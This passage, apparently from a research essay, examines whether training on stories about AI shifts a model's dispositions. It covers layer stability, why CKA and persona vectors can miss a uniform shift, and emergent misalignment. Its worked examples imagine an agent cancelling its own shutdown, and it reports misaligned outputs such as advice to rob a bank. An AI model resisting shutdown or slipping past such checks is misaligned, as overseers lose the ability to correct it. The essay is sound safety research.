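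This poses a problem for step 2, because a preserved semantic hub should protect an ability that does not depend on any language, yet this ability collapsed under one recipe and survived under another with nearly the same perplexity. The size of the loss also depends on the model. Without English in the training data, the puzzle score of Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed, while that of Gemma 2 9B fell from 51.9% to 43.6%. Elhady and colleagues attribute the milder losses in newer models to the fact that these models could already predict Basque fairly well. The team averaged the weight changes over all layers, so its results do not show whether the damage was in the middle layers.

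Ahuja and Blevins looked for the location of such damage. Besides the separate runs, they trained one Gemma model on all 32 languages together, for 25 billion tokens, and its reading comprehension fell from about 70% to 60%. They then moved a group of layers $G$ gradually back towards its original weights and left the other layers as trained:

$$\theta_G(\alpha)=\theta_G^{0}+\alpha\,(\theta_G^{\text{trained}}-\theta_G^{0})$$

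The group's weights are the new ones at $\alpha=1$ and the old ones at $\alpha=0$. Restoring the middle 19 layers recovered 7.7 points of comprehension, most of what the model had lost. The team also restored six layers at a time. Translation scores are in chrF, an overlap score like chrF++.

| Layers restored | Comprehension (points) | Translation (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
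| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |

The changes in layers 10 to 15 made the model worse at reading and better at translating, so the new middle layers were clearly not equivalent to the old ones. But the old layers worked well when placed between the new outer layers, and for reading they worked better than the layers that had trained alongside them. That would be surprising if the concepts had moved to new directions. The most natural interpretation is that the concepts largely kept their form, but the model's use of them changed enough to lower its comprehension score by several points.

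The separate runs on single language families lost almost no comprehension, even though every layer could change. They used less data and a different schedule, and it is unclear which of these preserved comprehension. This result and the Basque one suggest that whether the middle layers remain stable depends heavily on how the training is done.

### Stable in what respect?

Researchers also disagree, mostly without noticing, about what has to stay the same. One option is the weights. A standard way to take a weight matrix apart is the singular value decomposition:

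$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

For each $i$, the matrix takes the part of its input along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) compared these components in OLMo 2 models before and after continued pretraining on maths, instructions, code and general text. The singular values hardly changed, and restoring the old values in the trained matrices did not reduce the models' performance. The directions did change, and the team attributes the models' adaptation mainly to that.

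A matrix's effect can change substantially while its singular values stay the same. For example, a matrix that triples vectors pointing north and leaves those pointing east unchanged has singular values 3 and 1, and so does one that triples vectors pointing east and leaves those pointing north unchanged. Anyone who tracked only singular values would therefore have reported near-perfect stability in a model that was learning maths.

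Changes in the weights can also make the effect of training look larger than it is. Borodin and colleagues reset up to 60% of the attention heads, the parallel units in each attention part, to their earlier state without significantly reducing quality. In a 7-billion-parameter model, resetting about 15% of the heads raised maths accuracy by up to 4%. A rotation in a weight matrix also doesn't mean that concepts have moved. The directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ describe what a matrix does to vectors, and a matrix can start treating a concept differently while the concept's own direction stays the same. The team tested only the OLMo 2 family, so other models may behave differently.

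A second option is to look at which parts of the model are active. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, studied OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. They trained this mostly English model on 35 billion tokens in seven languages and recorded $q(e)$, the average share of a language's text that the router assigned to expert $e$. Its entropy measures how widely the text is spread:

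$$H=-\sum_{e=1}^{64} q(e)\,\log q(e)$$

Before the extra training, the model sent non-English text through relatively few experts, particularly in the middle and later layers. Training spread the text over more experts, so the routing entropy for these languages moved closer to that of English. By this measure, training reorganised the routing. But Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how much the choice of experts differed between languages. That difference stayed largely stable in the middle layers and grew mainly in the final ones, as step 2 would predict.

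The two results are compatible because all the languages can shift to a new set of experts together without growing further apart. Comparing languages within one model is therefore a poor way to detect a change they share. Comparing the old and new models' activations directly avoids this problem, although centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score for such comparisons, also misses some changes.

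A third use of "stable" describes how a finished model responds to interference. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) erased the vectors of a prompt's worked examples after a given layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the output changed. In Qwen3 models, this effect varied more from one layer to the next in the early layers than in the deep ones. The team called the deep layers stable and recommended freezing them during continued pretraining. But this test cannot show which layers would change during training.

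To test the recommendation, the team trained three versions of Qwen3-0.6B on Chinese text. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, the model scored 29.4% when only the lower half was trained, 26.6% when the whole model was trained, and 25.4% when only the upper half was trained. The questions have four options, so guessing would yield 25%. The ranking may be right, but two of the three scores are so close to chance that the models are hard to compare. The recommendation also conflicts with Ahuja and Blevins's finding that translation depends heavily on changes in the last layers, possibly because Qwen3 could already write Chinese.

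The swapping experiments use the fourth option, task scores, which have the advantage of measuring what the model does. But the Gemma results show that comprehension and translation scores can support opposite conclusions about the same six layers.

### New words or new conduct

Apart from the spectral study, almost all of this evidence comes from teaching a model a language. To see why that matters, consider what a single token of training does. The loss is $-\log p$ of the token that actually came next. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability it assigned, then

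$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z_i}=p_i-y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, so a token that the model already predicted confidently causes almost no change, while a surprising one causes a large change. In Basque text, nearly every word surprises Llama 2, and most of the surprise is about vocabulary, spelling and endings. Layers near the input and output can correct much of this.

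When a model trains on an English story in which a system responds to a shutdown notice, it already knows every word and all the grammar. Its error in predicting the response is therefore about what an AI does when someone shuts it down. If the model gives "cancelled" a probability of 0.5 and "accepted" 0.2, and the story continues with "accepted", training pushes the score for "accepted" up in proportion to 0.8 and the score for "cancelled" down in proportion to 0.5.

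If a training story has an AI system accept shutdown, the late layers could learn to predict the text by favouring one word after similar phrases, which would be a surface change. But in other stories in the corpus, the system will comply, step aside, or save its work and log off. Making the concept of accepting shutdown more active in the middle layers would improve all of these predictions at once. Training won't necessarily change the middle layers in this way, but a varied corpus makes this more likely.

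Bandarkar and colleagues found that training on Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese changed mainly the attention weights in the first and last few layers. Training on English maths problems, where the language was familiar but the content was new, left the first half of the model largely alone and changed the second half, including many feed-forward weights. When they returned the first five and last two layers of a maths model to their original state, the model kept its gains, so the improvement came from the layers between.

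*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar. On nearly every one of 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, some intermediate layer provided better features than the last one. Fine-tuning a model to write out its reasoning can also change how widely the token vectors spread out in the middle layers. Both examples involve fine-tuning rather than continued pretraining, and both concern skills rather than values. Still, English maths problems are closer to English stories about AI than Basque newspapers are, at least in what the model has left to learn from them.

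Borodin and colleagues found that further training on general text rotated the weights of attention heads less than training on maths or instructions did. A defender of step 2 could therefore reply that such stories, which look like ordinary web text, would also change a model less. But a small overall change in the weights may be enough to shift a default, such as how often an agent cancels its shutdown.

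The swapping experiments could not have detected such a shift, because Bandarkar and colleagues scored their hybrids on maths, and Ahuja and Blevins scored theirs on reading and translation. An experiment that scored the hybrids on values would be more informative.

Step 2 is reasonably secure if it claims only that concepts keep their form after a carefully managed language adaptation. The broader claim that the middle layers stay as they were is false, since changes there caused much of Gemma's loss of comprehension. The closest evidence on value-laden text in a language the model already knows is the English maths training, which changed the layers that must stay the same for step 2 to hold.

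## What can a measure of stability miss?

Suppose a team continued pretraining a model on stories about AI and found its middle-layer vectors 99.9% similar before and after. We could infer little about the model's behaviour from this similarity, even though it would look like good support for step 2. A direction that makes up a tiny part of a vector can still determine what the later layers do with it.

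### A small shift that reverses a decision

The simplest score for comparing two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(h,h')=\frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Take again the agent that faces a scheduled shutdown. Let its middle-layer vector $h$ have length 100, and suppose that training adds 5 units along a direction $v$ at right angles to $h$. The old and new vectors are then almost parallel:

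$$\cos(h,\,h+5v)=\frac{100^2}{100\sqrt{100^2+5^2}}\approx 0.9988$$

Suppose that a later layer combines everything relevant into one score, $s$, and that the agent allows the shutdown with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If this layer gives $v$ a weight of 1, the extra 5 units raise the score by 5. A score of −2 becomes 3, and the probability of allowing the shutdown rises from about 12% to 95%.

This example is an illustration, not a measurement of any model, but the reason behind it is general. When a vector of length $r$ shifts by a small amount $\delta$ at right angles to itself, cosine similarity falls by only about $\delta^2/2r^2$, while the score changes in proportion to $\delta$.

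Researchers more often compare whole sets of vectors, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing neural networks. They run the same inputs through both models and put the resulting vectors in the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. They then subtract the average row from every row, which gives $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. The linear version of CKA is

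$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert \tilde Y^{\top}\tilde X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde X^{\top}\tilde X\rVert_F\;\lVert \tilde Y^{\top}\tilde Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the inputs that resembled one another in the first model also do so in the second.

If training adds the same $5v$ to the vector for every input, the average row also moves by $5v$. Subtracting the average removes the shift, so $\tilde Y=\tilde X$ and CKA is exactly 1, indicating no change even though the agent has reversed its decision.

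A real shift is unlikely to be identical for every input. Suppose that only half of the test prompts put the model in the role of an AI agent, and only those receive the extra 5 units. If the centred vectors have a typical length of 100, vary equally along 100 directions, and varied independently of this split before the shift, CKA is about 0.99998, which few people would report as a change.

### A measured counterpart

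Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning produced something close to a constant shift in Gemma 3 12B. They trained the model on made-up scenarios in which it always had to choose the riskier of two options, or always the safer one. The model could then identify itself as risk-taking or cautious, although the training data didn't label the options or contain any such descriptions.

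The team used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so they could isolate the vector that fine-tuning added at each token. They compared these vectors for the last 20 tokens of a training example and of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along a single line, even though the battle had nothing to do with the training. When the team instead trained only one vector to add at layer 22, the model did as well as or better than the fine-tuned model on the questions about its attitude to risk.

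If the added vector is nearly constant, it would barely change CKA at the layer where it is added, but its size could vary from token to token. The experiment also covered only narrow fine-tuning of one model, so it shows that a single direction can carry a general attitude, not that continued pretraining usually works this way.

### How well do similarity scores track behaviour?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested CKA on BERT, an early language model. They took the vectors from its last layer and deleted principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary, starting with the directions of least variation. They counted the deletion as detectable once a score showed a bigger difference between the original and altered vectors than between two models trained from different random starting points.

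CKA did not reach that threshold until 97% of the components were gone. By then, a simple classifier that used the vectors to judge whether a text was positive or negative had dropped from 80% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of vectors to fit the other and measures the remaining difference, detected the damage when about 85% of the components were gone and accuracy was 70%.

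CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variation, so changes in other directions have little effect on it. A direction for accepting shutdown could easily be one of these others, because few texts in an ordinary test set involve shutdown.

The same team also tested whether similarity scores predict how models perform on unusual data. They fine-tuned or collected sets of 100 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, and computed rank correlations between differences in representation and differences in accuracy. For CKA, the correlation was 0.46 on a test for reliance on shallow word overlap, 0.23 on a test involving antonyms and 0.12 on one involving numbers. No other measure did well on the last two. The scores therefore predict performance least well in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones that test a disposition. *ReSi* (2024), a larger benchmark, also tests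 whether similarity measures track differences in models' predictions.

CKA can also be far too sensitive. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took a network's vectors for a set of photographs and moved some of them in a direction that did not affect how easily a classifier could separate the classes. As the distance grew, CKA between the original and altered vectors fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one image's vector far enough also lowered the score drastically.

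CKA is sensitive to nearly the opposite of what a test for changed dispositions should detect. Adding the same shift to the representations of all inputs leaves CKA at 1, though it could change how the model acts everywhere. CKA can fall towards 0 after a large shift confined to one kind of input, which is more like a surface change.

### How conduct can change around fixed middle layers

So far the middle-layer vectors have changed slightly. The weights of the middle layers need not change at all. Write the model as three blocks, with the early layers feeding the middle ones and the middle ones feeding the late ones:

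$$\text{output}=g_{\text{late}}\big(g_{\text{mid}}(g_{\text{early}}(x))\big)$$

Training can freeze $g_{\text{mid}}$ and still change the output through either of the other two.

Continued pretraining can change which concept the early layers map a situation to, even if the middle layers process each concept exactly as before. A shutdown notice might activate a concept of threat before training and one of routine maintenance afterwards, with both concepts already present in the model. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, provide an example from medicine. They continued training a 22-layer French model on biomedical text and found that temporarily switching to next-token prediction improved its average score on eight tasks by 2.8 points over the usual fill-in-the-blank training. Freezing layers 8 to 14 during the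 switch preserved the gain, while freezing layers 0 to 7 eliminated it. The improvement therefore did not depend on changing the weights in the middle layers, although this model classifies and labels text and does not act as an assistant.

A small change in a model's weights can greatly change its activations. In *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, Takagi (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 on records of simulated robots' movements. The weights changed little overall, yet CKA between the activations before and after fine-tuning was low in nearly every layer. Takagi attributes this to modest changes in the early layers' weights, whose effects the residual stream carried to every layer above.

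Changes in attention could also alter a disposition without disturbing the semantic hub. Tran and colleagues propose that the hub stays stable because attention routes a new language to it. If so, attention can presumably also route a shutdown notice to a different existing concept.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make Gemma take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and play safe otherwise. They added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, yet the model made the right choice on nearly all new examples of the same kind. When they restored the original model's attention queries, which help determine what information the last token picks up, the trigger stopped working. A constant shift can therefore produce conduct that depends on the situation. (The model did not learn to report that it had a trigger, so this behaviour generalised less well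 than the simple preference for risk.)

The late layers can also respond differently to an unchanged concept. Suppose the agent represents the shutdown notice as an instruction from its operators, with a strength of 4, and a late layer gives this concept a weight of −0.5. The score for allowing the shutdown is −2. If training changes the weight to 0.75, the score becomes 3, and the probability again rises from 12% to 95%. This time the middle-layer vector doesn't change, so cosine similarity and CKA both equal 1.

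The late layers help choose the command that the agent issues as well as the wording of its messages, so this change near the output can affect what the agent does. If Korean notices activate the same concept, the agent may also start allowing shutdowns in Korean. That would be a change of disposition, even though nothing in the middle layers has been re-weighted or reshaped.

Comparing weights can also miss a change in behaviour. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied GPT-2 before and after training on preferences between toxic and non-toxic text. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the weight vectors that promote toxic language were still there. Yet the model produced less toxic text, because many tiny changes worked together. This evidence comes from preference tuning of a small, old model.

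### Large changes that alter nothing

A low similarity score doesn't show that a disposition has changed, either. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out why for a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. Its middle vector is $h=W_1x$ and its output is $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)\,x=W_2W_1\,x$$

The middle vector changes from $h$ to $Qh$, but the next layer undoes the change. If $Q$ is a rotation that turns $h$ by 90 degrees, cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0 while the output stays the same. Rotations don't affect CKA, so it would still be 1, but it can fall if $Q$ stretches some directions more than others.

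Networks with nonlinear steps can also change their hidden activations with little or no change in their outputs. Braun and colleagues trained one to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images so that a plot of them looked like two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before. Davari and colleagues retrained an image classifier to make all its layers look alike according to CKA, or all look different. When they used the linear version of CKA, the classifier's accuracy, originally 85.9%, stayed at or above 85.4%.

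These researchers deliberately tried to separate representation from behaviour, so their results show that such a separation is possible, not that ordinary training produces it. Braun and colleagues also found that networks have much less freedom to separate the two if they must tolerate small random errors in their weights. Continued pretraining starts from the original model's weights, so the directions in the two models match at first. Elaborate rotations that cancel out are therefore probably rare in this setting. A small shift in a default is the more realistic worry because it requires no such coordination.

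### What would detect re-weighting?

The most direct check is to skip the centring step and calculate the average difference between the new and old vectors for the same $n$ inputs:

$$\bar\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h'_i-h_i)$$

In the worked example, the shift $\bar\delta$ that CKA discards is $5v$, which is the entire result. Switching to the Procrustes distance would not fix this, because Ding and colleagues also centre the vectors before computing that distance, as is standard.

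If researchers already have a direction $v$ for some value, they can also compare the projections $v\cdot h$ and $v\cdot h'$. Persona vectors, which track character traits, are one source of such directions. Comparing projections can reveal a shift that is tiny relative to the whole vector but large relative to the model's normal variation along $v$. Researchers should use prompts where the model has to act, in several languages, because an average over mostly irrelevant text could hide the change.

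Any of these measures needs a noise baseline. Touchent and de la Clergerie trained two models that differed only in random seed, and CKA between them was only about 0.50 overall. Between models with different training objectives, it was about 0.44. Without the seed comparison, 0.44 would look like evidence of a huge effect. In layers 0 to 7, by contrast, the change in objective made more than nine times as much difference as the seed.

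Mean shifts and projections in the middle layers can't detect a change in how the late layers respond. Researchers would also have to examine the late layers, or swap them between the models and see whether the agent's decisions change.

### Would a broad change leave a trace?

A defender of the argument can accept all this about CKA and still reply that a broad change should leave some trace in the middle layers. A disposition affects many situations, so the simplest way for a model to learn one is to change something those situations share. On this view, if careful measurement finds no trace, the dispositions are probably unchanged.

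*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that such traces exist. The researchers examined 33 models with narrow extra training, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents about false facts. For each model, they averaged the change in middle-layer activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. They converted this average into related words, and also added it back to the activations while the model wrote. An AI agent given the results identified the general subject of the extra training for 91% of the models, using at most five test prompts. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, using up to 50 prompts.

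The trace also affected the new model's predictions. When the team replaced that part of the new model's activations with the original model's, the new model became worse at predicting its own training documents.

This supports the defender's expectation but not the use of CKA, because the trace is an average shift, which centring removes. Traces can also fade faster than the effects of training. When Minder and colleagues mixed the false-fact documents with an equal number of ordinary texts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. One of the three models also lost much of its belief in the false facts, but the other two lost considerably less. Tice and colleagues used a similar mix in their continued pretraining on texts about AI, so a faint trace there would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

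Ordinary chat training is an even harder case for the defender. It changes a model's behavior broadly, yet Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of it with the same method. But they looked at the openings of random web texts, where nothing prompts the model to behave like an assistant, so a trace might well appear in conversations.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that if two representations are similar in a strict sense, based on how well the original input can be reconstructed from them, they are also similar for every task derived from that input. The defender might cite this result, but it concerns only what information the representations preserve. Adding $5v$ to every vector destroys no information, because anyone who knows about the shift can subtract it. The agent's later layers do not subtract it, so the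 agent allows the shutdown.

The reply is therefore a reasonable prediction about how models usually learn, but not a guarantee. Finding no mean shift along a shutdown direction, on prompts where the agent has to decide, would be much better evidence than a CKA of 0.99. Even then, the late layers might have begun to treat the same concept differently.

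## Do internal value directions stay fixed while behaviour changes?

Several studies come close to testing step 3, the claim that a model's dispositions lie in its middle-layer concept space. They compare directions for character traits (such as sycophancy) or values (such as fairness) at different stages of training, and shift a model's activations along these directions to see how its behaviour changes.

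The results partly support step 3. The directions exist, most of them form early, and pushing a model along one changes its behaviour. But training can greatly change how a model behaves while the direction stays recognisably the same.

### How to make a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in the residual stream that tracks a character trait and strengthens the trait when added. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding these vectors in assistant models, which they could instruct to behave badly. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method to base models, which only continue text. They described a character called Alex and had the model finish a sentence about him, such as one that begins with Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

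To get a vector for evil, they proceeded as follows:

1. Write pairs of descriptions, in which Alex either wants to cause harm or is committed to helping people.
2. Have the model continue 20 situations under five versions of each description.
3. Have another model score every continuation from 0 to 100 for the intended character and for coherence, and discard those that don't exceed 50 on both.
4. Average the residual-stream vectors at one layer over the words the model wrote, separately for the evil and the harmless Alex, and subtract one average from the other.

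The persona vector is therefore a difference of means:

$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

To steer a model, the team added a multiple of this vector while the model was writing:

$$h\leftarrow h+c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical length of the model's vectors at that layer, so $c=0.5$ means adding a vector half that long. Steering with a negative coefficient suppresses the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

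The subtraction makes persona vectors a poor test of whether a disposition has changed. Suppose that further training makes a model more evil in every context by adding the same vector $\delta$ to all its activations. Both averages move by $\delta$, and the difference between them stays the same:

$$(\bar h^{+}+\delta)-(\bar h^{-}+\delta)=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}=v$$

This is true even if $\delta$ points exactly along $v$. As with CKA, the subtraction hides the shift, so researchers would have to compare projections along $v$ on ordinary prompts, without the descriptions of Alex.

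### Four traits over six trillion tokens

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, the first after 4.2 billion tokens and the last after 6.1 trillion. They steered at layer 16 with $c=0.5$, except for humour, where they used layer 20 with $c=0.3$. They tested the vectors on 20 situations not used for extraction.

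The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or 13 billion tokens. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherently. In one test at 21 billion tokens, the model had to complete a sentence that began with Alex finding a security hole in a major system. Without steering, it advised taking steps to protect yourself. With the evil vector added, it wrote that Alex raised an army and took over the world's economy.

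Steering towards evil worked almost at full strength from the start, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end. Random directions and vectors made from the same texts with shuffled labels served as controls and had little effect. The real vectors worked three to ten times as well.

The directions kept moving after they first appeared. The cosine similarity between the earliest and final vectors for a trait was only about 0.3. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0, so 0.3 is a real but loose resemblance. Most of the movement happened early, and vectors from neighbouring checkpoints stayed similar throughout.

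The early vectors still steered the finished model. This may be partly because a push along the early vector also moves the model's activations 0.3 times as far along the final one. But more than one direction also seems able to evoke the same trait. The team made further evil vectors from dialogues and from short stories, and compared them with the one from descriptions of Alex. The cosines between the three were all below 0.5, yet in dialogue tests each raised the model's evil score by 19 to 26 points, from an unsteered average of about 1 out of 100.

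The two vectors produced somewhat different kinds of evil, however. The vector from descriptions more often led to characters who lash out when someone wounds their pride, while the one from dialogues led to more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little sadism. Similar differences appeared during pretraining, as sadism became more common in the continuations that the team used to make the evil vectors.

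A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that a model has rebuilt a trait from scratch, nor does successful steering show that the trait has stayed the same. For step 2, this means that a trait's direction can survive while its content changes noticeably.

### The same push after post-training

OLMo-3's post-training used example answers, then preferences, then rewards for answers that a program can check. Vectors from the base model could still steer the model after each stage, but how well they worked depended on the stage and the trait.

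Training on example answers weakened the effect of the impoliteness vectors and strengthened the others, possibly because traits are easier to draw out in a model that follows instructions. Preference training then reduced the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors, and the last stage changed little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

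Steering scores measure how much a trait increases when researchers add its vector, not how often the model shows the trait without steering. After preference training, adding the same vector had less effect. Later layers may have learned to respond less to an unchanged direction, or the direction may have shifted slightly, so that the old vector no longer matches it as well. Steering scores alone don't show which explanation is right. In either case, a direction from pretraining was still present and usable after preference training, although the model expressed it quite differently.

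The study repeated its experiments on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Vectors were present at the first available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Most of them still steered the post-trained model, with less suppression than in OLMo-3.

Evil was the exception. Evil vectors taken before the model had seen 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens hardly affected the post-trained version. The team steered less strongly toward evil ($c=0.3$) than toward sycophancy (0.5) or impoliteness (0.7), but later evil vectors did work at that same strength. Something late in training, though still before any continued pretraining, therefore seems to have mattered, which counts against the view that these directions are settled by then.

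### What this means for the persona selection model

According to the persona selection model, post-training picks out the Assistant from characters that the network learned in pretraining. If this is right, base models should already have usable directions for traits, and post-training should not erase them. The OLMo-3 results fit both predictions.

The results from Moskvoretskii and colleagues support only part of the theory. They studied four separate traits, and a character combines many. Their results show that some of the Assistant's traits existed before post-training, but not that the Assistant already existed as a character.

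The persona selection model also counts against step 4. If a base model holds a range of possible AI characters, a few thousand stories about AI systems that accept shutdown are evidence that this kind of character is typical. Training on them could make the model more likely to play that kind by default without teaching it any new concept. Anyone who defends the argument by using this theory to explain why the concept space is stable must therefore accept that training can easily change conduct by re-weighting the characters.

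### Moral foundations before and after post-training

Texts about AI may convey subtler values than character traits like evil. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five kinds of moral concern that psychologists call moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each.

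They used the same difference-of-means method to make a vector for each foundation from about 200 short scenarios. They then fed the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and measured how far each post's activation extended along the vector. At the best layer, posts about a foundation scored differently from a baseline of ordinary social norms in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations.

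The team takes this as evidence that moral structure emerges in pretraining. That is a fair reading of the larger gaps, but a gap of 0.16 means the two groups overlap almost entirely. Authority was usually the clearest foundation and loyalty the least clear.

Post-training then affected the families differently. The figures below show how much a steering push of a given relative size changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire.

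| Model | Gap between moral posts and baseline | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | care rose by 0.35 | rose from 0.41 to 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | sanctity rose by 0.25 | rose from 0.13 to 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all five fell, by 0.09 to 0.34 | fell to between a quarter and a half |

The gaps in Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed, moving by at most 0.14. Yu and colleagues describe post-training as selectively rewiring a structure that pretraining had already formed.

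The change was especially striking in Mistral, whose moral vectors had little influence on its answers before post-training and about 20 times as much afterwards. A team that checked only whether the model had directions for care or loyalty would have found them both times and missed this. The study is limited evidence that the directions stay fixed, because the researchers made new vectors for each model and chose the best layer for steering. It shows that both versions of a model distinguish the same moral concerns, but not that they use the same directions to do so. It also measures answers to a questionnaire, which may differ from what a model does as an agent.

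### Values with and without a prompt

These vectors are also hard to use for locating dispositions because the wicked Alex is a character the researchers asked for. A good novelist can write a convincing murderer without being murderous, and a vector made this way might likewise reflect what a model can portray more than how it tends to act.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values models express on their own (intrinsic expression) with those they express when told to (prompted expression). They gave 26,334 real user queries to several post-trained models, once with no system prompt and once with a prompt telling the model to hold a certain value, such as security or achievement. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The difference in mean activations between the two groups of answers gave one vector for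 intrinsic expression and another for prompted expression.

At every layer, the intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value pointed in partly the same direction. To see what each contained on its own, the team removed from one vector the part that lay along the other:

$$v_{\text{int only}}=v_{\text{int}}-\frac{v_{\text{int}}\cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}{v_{\text{prompt}}\cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}\,v_{\text{prompt}}$$

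They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and measured its answers to a questionnaire on ten values. The vectors came from English text, but the figures are averages over tests in five languages.

| Vector added | Six-point answers | Free-form answers, ten-point score |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
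| Prompted, without the intrinsic part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The shared part seems to carry much of the value's meaning, since removing it took away most of the intrinsic vector's effect on the six-point answers. Across all ten values, the shared directions for related values lay near each other, roughly as psychologists would arrange them. Outside the shared part, the prompted vector strongly favoured a few obvious keywords, such as "success" for achievement, while the intrinsic vector favoured a wider vocabulary.

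Han and colleagues' results are some of the best support for step 3. The values a model expresses unprompted correspond to vectors in its residual stream, and strengthening these vectors changes the model's answers even in other languages. But the study also gives reason to doubt that a prompted vector represents a model's disposition. Continued pretraining could change how a model expresses security or achievement unprompted, while the vector for playing a security-minded character stays the same. The study didn't compare models before and after training, so whether this happens is an open question.

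### Where the change lies when character does change

Researchers can also start with a model whose character has plainly changed and look for what differs inside it. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

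Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions paired with wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, and asked it 44 questions on other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not give answers like these.

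To find the cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation vector into a small number of features. In effect, it estimates the concept directions $c_i$ and strengths $a_i$ in the earlier formula for re-weighting and reshaping. Theirs had 2.1 million features, of which at most 64 could be active for any one token. They trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model as it read pretraining text, then applied it to the assistant before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by the change in average strength on the 44 questions:

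$$\Delta_i=\bar a_i^{\,\text{after}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

Unlike a persona vector, this measure keeps the average shift. The team steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose strength had risen most and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. In pretraining text, the most powerful of these responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

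Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The feature's average strength also separated all the misaligned models in the main experiments from all the aligned ones.

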